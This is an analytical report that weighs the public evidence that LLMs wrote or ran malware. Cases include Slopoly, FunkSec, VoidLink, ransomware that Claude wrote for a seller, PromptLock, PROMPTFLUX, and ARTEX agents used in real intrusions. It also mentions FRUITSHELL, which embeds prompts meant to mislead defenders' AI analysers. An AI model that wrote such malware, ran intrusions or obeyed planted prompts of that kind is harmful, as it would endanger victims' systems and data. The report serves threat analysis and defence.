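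Results are much worse when the list of possible sources is longer. In *AICD Bench*, detectors had to assign code to a human or to one of 11 families of models, such as OpenAI's or Google's Gemini. The best detector reached a macro-F1 of 0.33. It recognised 81 percent of the OpenAI samples but only 7 percent of the DeepSeek ones. It also labelled as human almost half of the code by StarCoder, an open family of coding models. When the code came from a model outside the training data, the detectors' average score for naming its family was 0.046.

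High accuracy can also be misleading. In the competition's version of this task, Chauhan and Nur found that ordinary training produced a detector with 88.4 percent accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.086. People had written 88.4 percent of the samples, so a program could get almost the same scores by labelling every sample as human-written.

X-Force would have had even more models to consider, because it had no reason to assume that Slopoly's author used a well-known commercial one. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* found that even models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, small by current standards, could write convincing PowerShell malware after extra training. Models of this size can run on consumer hardware. If a criminal trained one privately, no classifier would have been trained to recognise its code.

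X-Force was therefore right not to name a model, but its guess that the model was "less advanced" is harder to assess. Bisztray and colleagues write that a very small model is easy to distinguish from one like GPT-4, because its C programs differ in length and complexity and in whether they compile. The comparison is fair when both models are given the same task, but X-Force didn't know what Slopoly's author had asked for.

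## Other case reports: AI in malware and how it was shown

X-Force had to judge from the finished script whether AI had generated Slopoly. In other cases, investigators have had the malware author's statements, files from the author's server, an AI provider's records, or a program that contacts an LLM while it runs. These support different conclusions about what the AI did, and none shows by itself that the malware harmed anyone.

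### FunkSec: inference from code and pace

FunkSec is a ransomware group that appeared in late 2024. It claimed more than 85 victims that December, more than any other group, according to *FunkSec* (2025), a study by the security company Check Point's research team. Most versions of its ransomware reached VirusTotal, a public file-scanning service, from Algeria. The ransomware's author probably uploaded them, along with part of the source code.

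Check Point Research concluded that AI had probably helped with the development. The group's public scripts had long comments in perfect English, although its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. The ransomware's source code showed similar patterns. This is better evidence than the comments in Slopoly because it includes a sample of how the same people write without help. The fluent comments must have come from another source, but that could also have been copied code or a colleague with better English.

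The group also released a chatbot for criminal tasks, and some of its posts linked the ransomware to AI agents. But Check Point Research thinks the group probably gave an AI the source code and posted its reply, which would show only that an AI had read the code. Sergey Shykevich, who leads threat intelligence at Check Point, had more direct evidence. He told Raconteur that the ransomware's author had admitted to Check Point's researchers that they used generative AI, describing themselves as "a developer and not a coder". According to Shykevich, the author relied on both AI and other people, so the admission doesn't show how much of the code an LLM wrote. The group also wanted attention, which is a reason to treat its statements about AI with some caution.

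In August 2026 Unit 42 added that the speed of FunkSec's development suggested LLM assistance, citing seven builds in six days, from 1 to 6 January 2025. Unit 42 mentions seven variants in its text but lists eight FunkSec files in its table, and its total of 12 files across five malware families requires all eight. Two of the files may belong to one variant.

The pace is weak evidence with either number. A programmer gets a new build each time they run the compiler, which may be many times a day when they are fixing bugs. They could make eight builds by changing little more than the ransom note or a setting. The amount of new code in each build would be much more informative, but Unit 42 didn't report it. The project names left in the files, such as "Darkzone" and "Darkfunk", fit a developer who kept renaming the same project. Part of the source code was on VirusTotal by 15 December, so the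 January builds weren't written entirely from scratch.

Check Point Research also found a lot of repetition in the compiled ransomware, which calls its main encryption routine from five places and twice in a row runs the step that disables security software. AI agents can produce similar clutter when they keep extending their own code, but so can a careless beginner, and the analysts did not list the repetition as a sign of AI.

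The number of real victims is uncertain. Some of the data FunkSec published came from older leaks by hacktivists (people who hack for political causes), and the group sometimes demanded as little as $10,000. NCC Group's *Monthly Threat Pulse* (2025) attributed 18 percent of December's 574 ransomware attacks, or about 103, to FunkSec. Check Point Research warned that such counts often rely on the attackers' own claims. A group that invents victims can therefore rank first.

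Unit 42 has firmer evidence that somebody used the ransomware. After excluding test accounts, it found the files on customers' machines and reported that its products blocked them. All eight file fingerprints match files Check Point had listed in January 2025. One is version 1.5, which the group had advertised with a screenshot showing only three antivirus engines detecting it. FunkSec therefore reached real organisations, and its author probably used AI, but nobody has shown that an LLM wrote most of the ransomware.

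### VoidLink: recovered development files

VoidLink is a C2 framework for Linux servers, with special functions for cloud systems. Its quality at first made Check Point's analysts think that an advanced group had put a lot of work into it. They then found source code, plans and test reports in a directory the developer had left open on a server. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), published on 20 January, used these files to argue that one person had probably directed an AI that wrote almost all of the framework.

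The developer had used TRAE, a programming tool with a built-in AI assistant. TRAE automatically saves parts of the user's instructions in helper files, and the developer seems to have copied these files to the server with the source code. The earliest plans date from 27 November 2025 and set out 20 weeks of work for three teams, each using a different programming language. A test report from 4 December records a working program of more than 88,000 lines. By then, a compiled copy was on VirusTotal.

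Check Point Research compared the plans with the source code and found that the code closely followed the plans' rules, even in the layout of file headers. When its researchers gave the plans to a model in the same tool, the model gradually produced code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This test shows that an AI could have built the framework from those plans, but a human programmer could also have followed them.

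The volume of code makes a human programmer much less plausible. If the project began on 27 November, 88,000 lines in seven days is about 12,600 lines a day, far more than one person could write and test by hand. Unless much of the code already existed, this speed is much stronger evidence of AI use than FunkSec's eight builds.

Some of VoidLink's code existed before the first recovered plan. The instructions pointed the AI to a small existing codebase, though Check Point Research thinks the AI then rewrote it from end to end. Cisco Talos also knows of several VoidLink victims, the earliest from September 2025, more than two months before that plan. Talos doesn't see a contradiction, because it thinks the early attacks used version 1.0 and the plans describe version 2.0.

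If Talos is right, the developer already had a version that attackers could use on victims, so the claim that VoidLink went from concept to working malware in less than a week needs correcting. The recovered plans don't show who or what wrote that earlier version. The AI may still have written most of the second one. Check Point lacked the full conversation between the developer and the AI, so it couldn't measure how much code the developer wrote or repaired by hand. Even with these gaps, the VoidLink files are the best public evidence that an LLM wrote most of a large and capable piece of malware.

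Cisco Talos attributes the attacks to a group it calls UAT-9921, which may have been active since 2019. The victims were mostly technology companies, with some in finance, and the attackers didn't seem to use AI during the break-ins. Talos could not rule out that the activity was a red-team exercise, an authorised test that imitates an attack. VoidLink records every action and has a view-only role for supervisors, features that suit work under legal oversight better than crime.

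The two companies also differ on who built VoidLink. Talos writes that several teams seem to have shared the development, but Check Point thinks the three teams existed only in an AI-written plan.

Check Point's analysts first took VoidLink's code for the work of a skilled group and changed their minds only after finding the development files. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's involvement as "often invisible in the finished artifact". If that is right, analysts who look for needless comments and false labels will mostly catch careless authors, and known cases like Slopoly will make AI-generated malware look cruder than it is.

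### A ransomware seller in a provider's records

An AI provider can sometimes read the conversation in which its model wrote the code. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that a UK-based criminal, whom it calls GTG-5004, had used Claude to develop ransomware and had been selling it on dark-web forums since at least January. The ransomware cost $400, a kit with a control panel and C2 tools cost $800, and a crypter cost $1,200. The seller advertised the products on criminal forums but said they were for education and research only.

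Anthropic could follow the seller's work from basic encryption to features that hinder analysis and recovery, and finally to delivery and C2. It concluded that the seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix the harder parts without Claude.

The records are very good evidence that Claude wrote much of the code, but weaker evidence that the seller couldn't have written it alone. Someone who could program but preferred to delegate would leave similar conversations. This matters because Anthropic uses the case to argue that, with AI, people no longer need technical skill to make ransomware.

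Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's account of the case, which includes prices and forum posts but no conversations with the seller or file fingerprints. Without the fingerprints, other companies can't check whether the ransomware appeared in attacks they investigated. Anthropic named no victims and gave no sales figures. It had some reason to play down the case because its product had helped a criminal, but it also had a reason to publicise the case because it could report that it had caught the seller and banned the account.

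The same Anthropic report links another set of conversations to malware files. A Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well used Claude to write malware disguised as ordinary programs such as Zoom. Samples appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code. They were uploaded from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the developer may already have been using the malware on victims. But malware authors also upload their own files to see which scanners detect them, as FunkSec's author apparently did, so the uploads don't prove there were victims.

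Provider records can also show that an LLM only worked on existing code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state-sponsored group, TEMP.Zagros, that gave Gemini a script and asked for help with it. The script contained the address of the group's C2 server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. An analyst with only the finished script would have had trouble recognising the mixed authorship.

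### Malware that calls an LLM

AI-integrated malware usually contains the prompts it sends to an LLM, so anyone with a copy can confirm the LLM use without trusting a provider or interpreting the author's style. But the prompts don't show that an LLM wrote the malware, and a person may have written all of its code.

The clearest example is PromptLock, which the security company ESET (2025) announced in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program contained fixed prompts for an open model from OpenAI to write short scripts, which the program then ran to search for, copy and encrypt files. ESET had found it on VirusTotal rather than in an attack, and thought it was either a proof of concept or unfinished.

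PromptLock turned out to be academic research. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* identifies it as a prototype by Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and colleagues. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 3 September ESET added a note about the program's origin but still described it as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

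*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the prototype, describes how the team divided the work between people and the model. The team designed and built the main program, including the prompts and the component that runs the scripts. The LLM wrote the malicious scripts only after the program had started, so each run could produce different ones. The prototype could not break into a computer, gain extra rights or spread across a network, and the team assumed that an attacker had already got in.

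The prompts in PromptLock show which part the model was supposed to write during an attack, but not who wrote the rest. The researchers could have written the main program themselves or used a coding assistant, and the calls to the model would look the same. If X-Force is right, an LLM wrote the whole Slopoly script, but the script, by contrast with PromptLock, never contacted one.

Google found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. It is a dropper, a program that installs other malware, and it prompts Gemini for new code that antivirus software won't recognise. One version requests a complete rewrite every hour. This would make it polymorphic in a way Slopoly was not, but the author had switched off the function that replaces the old code. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and couldn't yet compromise a victim's device or network. Its file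 names resemble lures used by financially motivated criminals, but Google did not attribute it to anyone.

In February 2026 ESET described PromptSpy, Android malware that lets an attacker watch and control a phone. It uses Gemini only to work out where to tap to stop the user or the system from closing it, because menus differ between phone makers. An earlier version, which ESET calls VNCSpy, had the remote control but not the AI function, so the developers added an LLM to existing malware. The calls to Gemini are not evidence that AI wrote either version.

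ESET had not seen PromptSpy in its telemetry and thought it might be a proof of concept. But someone had set up a website to distribute it and another that imitated a bank, apparently to target users in Argentina, so ESET considered it possible that the malware was already in use.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's later *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, another program that requests code from Gemini while it runs. Google thinks one person or a small group made it, and that it too is probably a proof of concept.

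Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT28, a Russian government-backed group, was using the PROMPTSTEAL malware against Ukraine in June 2025. It queried an LLM for commands to collect documents and system information, then ran them. This was the first time Google had seen malware query an LLM in a live operation. The purpose was apparently espionage rather than extortion.

A prompt inside a file doesn't always mean that the malware uses an LLM, so an investigator who finds one still has to work out what it is for. FRUITSHELL, a publicly available PowerShell tool that gives an attacker remote control, contains prompts meant to mislead the AI systems that defenders use to analyse suspicious files. Google has seen attackers use FRUITSHELL.

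### Where Slopoly fits

The table compares the cases by two questions that news reports often run together.

| Case | Best public evidence about AI | Did an LLM write the malware? | Did it reach real victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopoly | The style and mistakes of one script | Likely | Yes, in one ransomware attack |
| FunkSec | Comments and the author's reported admission | Probably some of it | Yes, but many claimed victims are doubtful |
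| VoidLink | Instructions, plans and source code | Very probably most of version 2.0 | Yes, unless the attacks were authorised tests |
| GTG-5004's ransomware | The provider's records | Almost certainly much of it, if Anthropic is right | None named |
| PromptLock | Prompts in the program and a research paper | The scripts it ran, but the rest is unknown | No |
| PROMPTFLUX | Prompts in the program | Unknown | None known |
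| PromptSpy | Prompts in the program | Unknown | None confirmed |

Of the four cases in which investigators claimed AI authorship, Slopoly has the weakest evidence. The evidence for FunkSec is slightly stronger because Check Point could compare the code comments with the members' own English and the author reportedly admitted using AI. The evidence is much stronger for VoidLink and the ransomware in Anthropic's report.

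However, Slopoly has some of the best evidence of use in a real crime. X-Force found it in a ransomware attack, whereas Anthropic named no victims and Talos could not rule out an authorised test.

This pattern probably arises because investigators have access to different evidence. Companies that respond to break-ins see the victim's computers but rarely the developer's, while AI providers see the development but usually lose track of the code once the user copies it. VoidLink comes closest to having both kinds of evidence, because Check Point found the development files and Talos found the victims.

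IBM places Slopoly in a first stage of AI adoption, and lists PromptSpy, PromptLock, PROMPTFLUX and VoidLink as examples of a second. The stages describe how much attackers rely on AI, not when the malware appeared. PROMPTFLUX and PromptLock, which appeared in 2025, and VoidLink's plans all predate X-Force's discovery of Slopoly.

VoidLink differs from the other three because neither Check Point nor Talos reported that it calls an LLM. Like Slopoly, it is AI-generated malware, but its developer gave the AI detailed specifications and had it test each stage. Slopoly's mediocre quality is therefore a poor guide to what criminals could already make with AI when X-Force found it.

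### Was Slopoly the first?

Some coverage presents Slopoly as the first AI-generated malware in a criminal ransomware attack. X-Force did not make this claim.

FunkSec's ransomware is an earlier candidate for AI-assisted malware used in real attacks. It was on organisations' machines about a year before X-Force found Slopoly, and Check Point had already judged that AI probably helped to develop it. If "likely" is enough for Slopoly, then FunkSec deserves serious consideration too.

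Slopoly could still count as first if the definition required an LLM to have written most of the malware, or if it included only successful attacks. Nobody has shown that an LLM wrote most of FunkSec's malware, but X-Force has only inferred this for Slopoly. Unit 42 reported that its products blocked the FunkSec files it saw, and FunkSec's own victim list is unreliable. Still, it would be surprising if all the group's claimed attacks had failed or never happened.

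Other candidates have even less public evidence. A customer of the seller in Anthropic's report could have used the ransomware at any time in 2025. Unit 42 suggests that AI sped up the making of an installer for the Oyster backdoor, but doesn't explain what it bases this on.

More narrowly, Slopoly may be the first publicly described case in which investigators of a ransomware attack found a backdoor that an LLM had probably written. Confirming even this would require knowing what was in unpublished attacks.

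Claims of a "first" in AI malware have a poor record. Recorded Future counted four reports of a "first-ever" kind of AI malware or AI attack between July and November 2025, including one on PromptLock, and noted that other researchers dismissed many of the claims as academic, experimental or underwhelming. In early 2026, Check Point announced another first for VoidLink, and ESET announced one for PromptSpy. Criminals had been able to ask chatbots for code for about three years before X-Force found Slopoly, so an earlier ransomware attack probably used an AI-written script that nobody recognised as such.

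## Counts and field observation: how often AI turns up in real attacks

Individual cases can't show how often attackers use AI-written malware, because only the ones somebody noticed get published. Measuring that would require a count across many attacks. The closest attempts are two studies, one of incidents and one of files, by Unit 42, a group at the security company Palo Alto Networks that investigates break-ins and researches malware.

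### Signs of AI in 750 incidents

The *Global Incident Response Report 2026* from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 draws on more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries. X-Force cites Unit 42 to support its view of Slopoly, but the closest match in the report comes from a single ransomware investigation. Responders recovered scripts that the attackers had used to install malware, spread through the network and weaken its security software. The scripts had unusually thorough comments, came in variants that seemed to share a template, and included fallback steps.

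The report calls these features "consistent with AI-assisted development", a weaker claim than X-Force's "likely". Both claims depend on the same kind of evidence, so the second case does little to confirm the first. If thorough comments turn out to be a poor sign of an LLM, both become less credible. Templated variants are even weaker evidence of AI use, since malware builders produced them long before chatbots existed.

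A few other incidents in the report involve AI more clearly. One criminal who had stolen data but had no plan for the extortion used an LLM to write the demands, then read them out in a video, in bed and visibly drunk. In another case, an insider used their employer's own AI assistant to write and debug a script for disrupting the company's systems. Investigators could reconstruct this, presumably because the assistant belonged to the victim, and would have had much less evidence if the insider had used a chatbot at home.

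In its study of 750 incidents, Palo Alto Networks gives examples of AI use but doesn't say how many incidents showed signs of it. The company describes attackers' use of AI in 2025 as routine, but says much of it happens on the attackers' own systems, where responders can't see it.

Some of the company's staff have since been more reserved. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, Andy Piazza, its senior director of threat intelligence, said that AI-enabled campaigns were more prominent in the media than in practice, and that the team had seen no meaningful shift in what attackers could do. His colleague Richard Emerson put more weight on gains in speed and scale. He mentioned a case where an AI agent worked through an extortion operation from start to finish, though not fully autonomously.

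### Why the speed figure does not isolate AI

The best-known finding in the incident report is that the fastest quarter of intrusions in 2025 reached data theft within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes the year before. Palo Alto Networks presents this as a sign of AI's effect on attacks.

The measurement starts when the attackers first get in and ends when they take data, so it leaves out the time they spent writing malware beforehand. Getting a backdoor from an LLM in an hour instead of writing it in a week would not change the figure. The figure could support only IBM's other claim, that AI-generated malware makes attacks faster to carry out.

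Even for that claim, the figure lacks a comparison between intrusions with and without AI, and other things changed in the same year. Attackers encrypted data in 78 percent of extortion cases, down from 92 percent, and a crew that only wants to steal data can skip some of the preparation for encrypting a whole network. Online business software was relevant to 23 percent of investigations, up from 18 percent, and an attacker with a stolen password for such software may be able to download the data without breaking into the company's network. The mix of clients who call for help also varies from year to year.

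The drop from 285 to 72 minutes also makes the change look bigger than it was. The share of incidents that reached data theft in under an hour rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 22 percent in 2025, a difference of roughly 22 incidents in a caseload of 750. Only about 6 percent of incidents in 2024 took between one hour and 285 minutes, so a small shift towards faster attacks was enough to lower the 25 percent mark by more than three hours.

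The median time from intrusion to data theft was two days. The Slopoly attackers stayed for more than a week, so their case is not a good example of a fast attack.

Palo Alto Networks also mentions that its staff, with AI's help, simulated an attack that reached data theft in 25 minutes. The simulation is evidence of what AI might make possible, but real attackers can be fast for other reasons.

The dates are also slightly uncertain. The report refers to calendar year 2025, but the press text in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) dates the incidents to between October 2024 and September 2025. Both periods end before X-Force found Slopoly.

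### A census of 405 files

For its August 2026 census, Unit 42 started from malware instead of victims. It collected 405 AI-related files from its own scanning service, VirusTotal and published research, then searched its customers' records for each file's fingerprint.

Twelve of the files, or 3 percent, had appeared on customers' computers. A separate search of files that firewalls and computers had forwarded for scanning found 15 to 20. According to the census, the company's products blocked every attempted delivery to a customer.

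The largest group among the rest was code published to demonstrate a technique. Some of it could attack only the machine it ran on or a private test network, and some directed ransom payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw money. Another group came from organisations testing their own defences, often by uploading the same file several times in a short period. The remaining files were ordinary malware with AI branding, such as programs with "ChatGPT" in their names that secretly mine cryptocurrency. These can harm people who download them, but AI's only role is to attract downloads.

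Unit 42 treated "verbose debug logging that no operational threat actor would leave enabled" as one sign of research code. But Slopoly kept a detailed log on a victim's server during a real ransomware attack, so some of the supposed research code may be the work of careless criminals. It is harder to attribute code to careless criminals when it was uploaded from a university or contains an unusable ransom address.

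The 12 files found on customers' computers had quite different connections to AI.

| Malware | Files | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several research teams think an LLM helped to write it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe finder that installs a backdoor | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a booby-trapped AI application |
| Installer for the Oyster backdoor | 1 | Unit 42 suggests that AI sped up the writing of such installers |
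| Rhadamanthys, which steals passwords and other data | 1 | It arrived at the end of an infection chain that used AI |
| Fake part of a Chinese security product | 1 | It appeared in campaigns with AI-themed lures |

The FunkSec files and the Oyster installer are the only samples with any suggestion that AI wrote the malware itself. They total nine files, eight of them from FunkSec. Recipe Lister was the most widespread, reaching more than 50 organisations and setting off about 9,600 alerts, but the census gives no evidence that an LLM wrote it. A stricter definition of AI malware would exclude most of these alerts.

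Unit 42 concludes that existing defences still work because AI changes how attackers write malware but not how it runs. That is plausible for a script like Slopoly, which behaved much like a handwritten backdoor. But researchers already knew about every file in the collection, so the perfect blocking record is weak evidence that defences would stop AI-written malware nobody has found.

#### What the 3 percent leaves out

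The census came out in August 2026, but the records of customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, before the Slopoly attack. A file created after June 2025 could not appear in those records, however many victims it reached. Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 405 files were created after that month.

The records also cover only one company's customers, who pay for protection. A town council with an old antivirus program might see different malware. The search also looked only for exact copies of known files. If a criminal altered AI-written malware for each target, as the Interlock group did with most of its tools, the copy on VirusTotal would not match the one on a customer's computer.

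More fundamentally, the census contains no ordinary malware for comparison. The study did not time developers or compare success rates, although headlines such as SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* suggest that it measured both speed and success. VirusTotal receives files from all over the world, and many ordinary malicious files there may never reach this company's customers either. If the same search with 405 conventional samples had also found 12, AI-linked malware would be no less successful than the rest.

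The 3 percent is the share of known AI-linked files that reached one company's customers, not the share of attacks that involve AI. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a claim about the share of attackers. In it, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says that all of them could be assumed to use AI in some way. Both statements could be true, but neither gives the share of attacks in which an LLM wrote some of the malware, which anyone would need to judge how unusual Slopoly was.

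### Did AI agents become the second stage?

X-Force expected AI agents to be the second stage in criminals' adoption of AI, after AI-written malware like Slopoly. Reports of attackers using agents in real break-ins became much more common within about six months.

In September 2026 Google described a campaign by a suspected financially motivated attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker used a group of AI agents there to collect thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The agents fixed problems without an operator's help.

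Most of the attention that autumn went to ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A user sets a goal in ordinary language, and a team of agents tries to reach it using the LLM the user has connected. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates the program's release to July 2026, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives August. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October after reports of abuse, but copies continued to circulate.

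According to the FBI, attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and many other kinds of organisation. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The agents produced a lot of conspicuous traffic, but the attacks moved so fast that defenders had little time to react.

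The three-hour figure also lacks a baseline. The FBI doesn't say how long the same attackers would have needed without ARTEX, and Unit 42's responders were already seeing data theft within an hour in 2024. The three-hour and 72-minute figures can't be compared because they measure different parts of an attack.

One number in the alert seems to have needed correcting. The FBI's 13 November version says that a compromise affecting ConnectWise Cloud Backup customers "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. The text in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, instead describes attempted sign-ins to those accounts. Attempted sign-ins don't show that anyone got in, so the 2,250 shouldn't be counted as victims.

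#### Who used ARTEX

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that abused the tool, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet. Four of the six have names ending in "Typhoon", Microsoft's label for Chinese state groups, or "Sleet", its label for North Korean ones. Microsoft says the groups used ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as exploring networks and attacking passwords.

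Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) and the FBI also warn that such tools let less skilled people carry out attacks. That may well be happening, but the groups Microsoft names are better evidence for the first effect than for the second. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, refers to "forward leaning" attackers who had begun moving from asking chatbots questions to using agents.

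Researchers have tried to count ARTEX installations by searching the internet for its control panels. The FBI cited more than 1,600 in early November. By December, The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) put the number at 8,427, about 90 percent of which had first appeared after the developer withdrew the tool. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a user who moves to a new server may be counted twice. Some of the panels presumably belong to legitimate testers or curious people, and the searches miss panels hidden behind firewalls. The total is good evidence of interest in ARTEX but doesn't measure how many attacks used it.

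X-Force's forecast has held up well overall, with some differences. Its examples of the second stage were mostly programs that call an LLM from the victim's device, whereas the agents that spread in 2026 typically run on the attacker's own servers and use ordinary hacking tools. These agents also haven't replaced AI-written scripts, since an attacker can use both in the same operation.

### Which ransomware groups use agents

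The forecast looks less certain for ransomware. BushidoToken (2026), an analyst who tracks ransomware daily, noticed in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* that affiliates of leading groups such as Akira, Qilin and Rhysida were "conspicuously absent" from reports about AI agents. Affiliates are the criminals who carry out attacks with a group's ransomware. Rhysida is the group with the closest known ties to Hive0163. BushidoToken found only two exceptions among the established groups, while smaller and newer groups were experimenting more openly.

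| Attackers | Reported use of AI | Reported bill for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| WhiteArmor | Ran ARTEX | Not given |
| Settra | Used general AI tools | Not given |
| n0n | Used AI coding agents to assist its operations | More than $7,000 |
| An affiliate of INC and Lynx | Coordinated attacks on firewalls and on systems behind them | $4,500 |
| An affiliate of INC and The Gentlemen | Ran intrusions through agents | $23,900 |

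BushidoToken gives several reasons why the leading ransomware affiliates might avoid AI. They attack large companies with round-the-clock security teams, so an AI agent's mistakes could get them caught. They often buy access from brokers, so they have less use for tools that mainly help attackers get in. Commercial AI services may keep records or close their accounts, and running a good model privately requires expensive hardware that is hard to import into Russia.

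The point about clumsiness has some support, since the FBI reports that endpoint protection blocked ARTEX's attempts to reach the servers that control a Windows network. But at least one ransomware group has used an agent after getting in. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) describes attackers who gave an AI coding agent stolen credentials or an existing route into the network, then used it for the hands-on part of the attack. BushidoToken's article doesn't include this case, though Aurora may not count as a leading group. The 3AM operation, which divided the work between a person and an agent, is another recent example.

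The argument from cost is weaker. The median ransom payment in Palo Alto Networks' 2025 cases was $500,000, so the largest reported AI bill, $23,900, is less than 5 percent of that. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) reports AI costs of no more than $1,500 for some ARTEX campaigns. For a profitable crew, the risk of losing a victim through an AI agent's mistakes probably matters more than the price of the model.

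#### SOCRadar's evidence on the exceptions

BushidoToken took both exceptions and their bills from the security company SOCRadar. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes affiliates of the two groups running what it calls an AI-driven intrusion ecosystem. Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026) reports that the company found seven exposed servers with AI conversations, stolen credentials and 46 builds of encryption software.

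The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes records containing 8,257 messages in 133 sessions, which pointed to an estimated 62 target organisations. A human wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, while the AI agents carried out the work. The operators' logs showed mixed results against the security software that large companies use. SOCRadar thought that reused passwords had helped the operators more than anything else. In one case, a single password opened the victim's remote access, servers, backups and security tools.

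If the $23,900 covered all 62 targets, the AI cost about $385 per target. The cost per victim would be higher if some of the attacks failed, and neither figure includes the time a person spends reviewing every step. The case is strong evidence that ransomware affiliates used agents in real intrusions, but much weaker evidence that the agents made those intrusions more successful.

The other exception is part of a much larger operation called FortiBleed. SOCRadar links INC and Lynx to this campaign, in which it says about 20 people targeted more than 430,000 firewalls. SOCRadar's *FortiBleed Unmasked* (2026) connects the campaign with an AI tool called CyberStrike, which BushidoToken calls CyberStrikeAI. Trend Micro (2026) counts at least 12 ransomware attacks that began with access from FortiBleed. These numbers shouldn't be credited to AI, because the campaign collected passwords with a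 custom tool and nobody has reported how many of the 12 attacks involved an agent.

BushidoToken may also understate the importance of the exceptions. The Gentlemen was responsible for 300 incidents in three months, more than any other group, according to ReliaQuest figures in Palmer's *The Gentlemen Overtakes Qilin as Most Prolific Ransomware Threat* (2026). Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke The Gentlemen* (2026) counted about 332 published victims in the first five months of 2026. So an affiliate of perhaps the year's busiest ransomware group was using agents. The group's other affiliates may not have been, since affiliates choose many of their own tools.

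A lack of reports also doesn't mean that attackers aren't using agents. SOCRadar learned about the agents because the operators left servers exposed, and WhiteArmor ran ARTEX from a server already tied to its public website. Careful criminals make fewer such mistakes, so if leading affiliates are as careful as BushidoToken thinks, they would be missing from the reports whether or not they used agents. Agents are noisy, so responders ought to notice some of them inside victims' networks, but can't always tell that an AI was behind the attack.

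### How quiet use goes uncounted

AI help with writing code is harder to spot than an AI agent. BushidoToken thinks the leading ransomware affiliates probably use private models to write scripts, disguise code and sort through stolen documents, and that outsiders would rarely find out.

In May 2026 somebody leaked the internal chats of a group called The Gentlemen. KELA (2026) found that the group's administrator had "vibe-coded" a control panel in three days, meaning an AI wrote most of the code from plain instructions. The administrator warned the others that they still had to understand the AI's code and correct it by hand. Sophos' *GOLD SHERWOOD*, a profile of the group, says the chats pointed to use of the Chinese model DeepSeek, but it was unclear how affiliates used it.

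The criminals ran the panel on their side, so a company investigating one of the group's attacks would have had no reason to see the panel's code. Without the leak, a count based on victims' computers would have recorded no AI use in this case.

As a hypothetical example of how large the gap could be, suppose attackers use an LLM to write code for 400 of 1,000 ransomware attacks. In 300 of those, the code stays on the attackers' servers or reaches the victim only in compiled form. The other 100 leave a readable script, but the attackers delete the script in half of those cases before anyone investigates. Analysts recognise an LLM's work in ten of the remaining 50 and publish one.

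In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks, attackers use an LLM in 40. Ten of those 40 leave a readable script, five of the scripts survive, and analysts recognise and publish one. The public then knows of one case, but the same single report could appear if attackers had used an LLM in only four of the 100 attacks. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of published cases whether the rate was 40 percent or 4 percent.

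Wrongly attributing scripts to an LLM can also distort the count. In the first example, 600 attacks involved no LLM. If responders recovered readable scripts from 300 of them and wrongly attributed 5 percent of those to an LLM, they would count 15 false cases alongside the ten real ones. More reports like X-Force's might therefore mean that criminals are using AI more, that analysts are looking for it more often, or both.

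An incident response company could produce a much better estimate from evidence it already has. It could collect every readable script from a year of ransomware cases, mix in scripts whose origin it knows, and have analysts label each one as AI-generated or human-written without knowing which scripts were added. The company could then use the known scripts to measure the analysts' error rate and correct the total. This would still miss compiled malware and anything that stayed on the attackers' servers, but it would give a rate for the kind of script X-Force found.

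## Experiments and trials: how much time AI saves a malware developer

IBM claims that criminals can build malware "in a fraction of the time it used to take," but X-Force did not measure how long Slopoly took to build or how long the same person would have needed without an LLM. The time without an LLM is especially hard to guess. Hive0163 already had a PowerShell backdoor, so a member with the source code might have adapted it within hours, while an operator without that code might have needed days.

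The claim could also be true but unimportant. If a competent programmer could write a script as simple as Slopoly in four hours, a tenfold speed-up would save 3.6 hours.

Experiments can give a rough baseline for the time AI saves by having similar people do the same task with and without it. No published trial appears to have timed anyone writing a backdoor. The closest trials use hacking exercises, and most measure how far people got, not how long they took.

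### Trials with people

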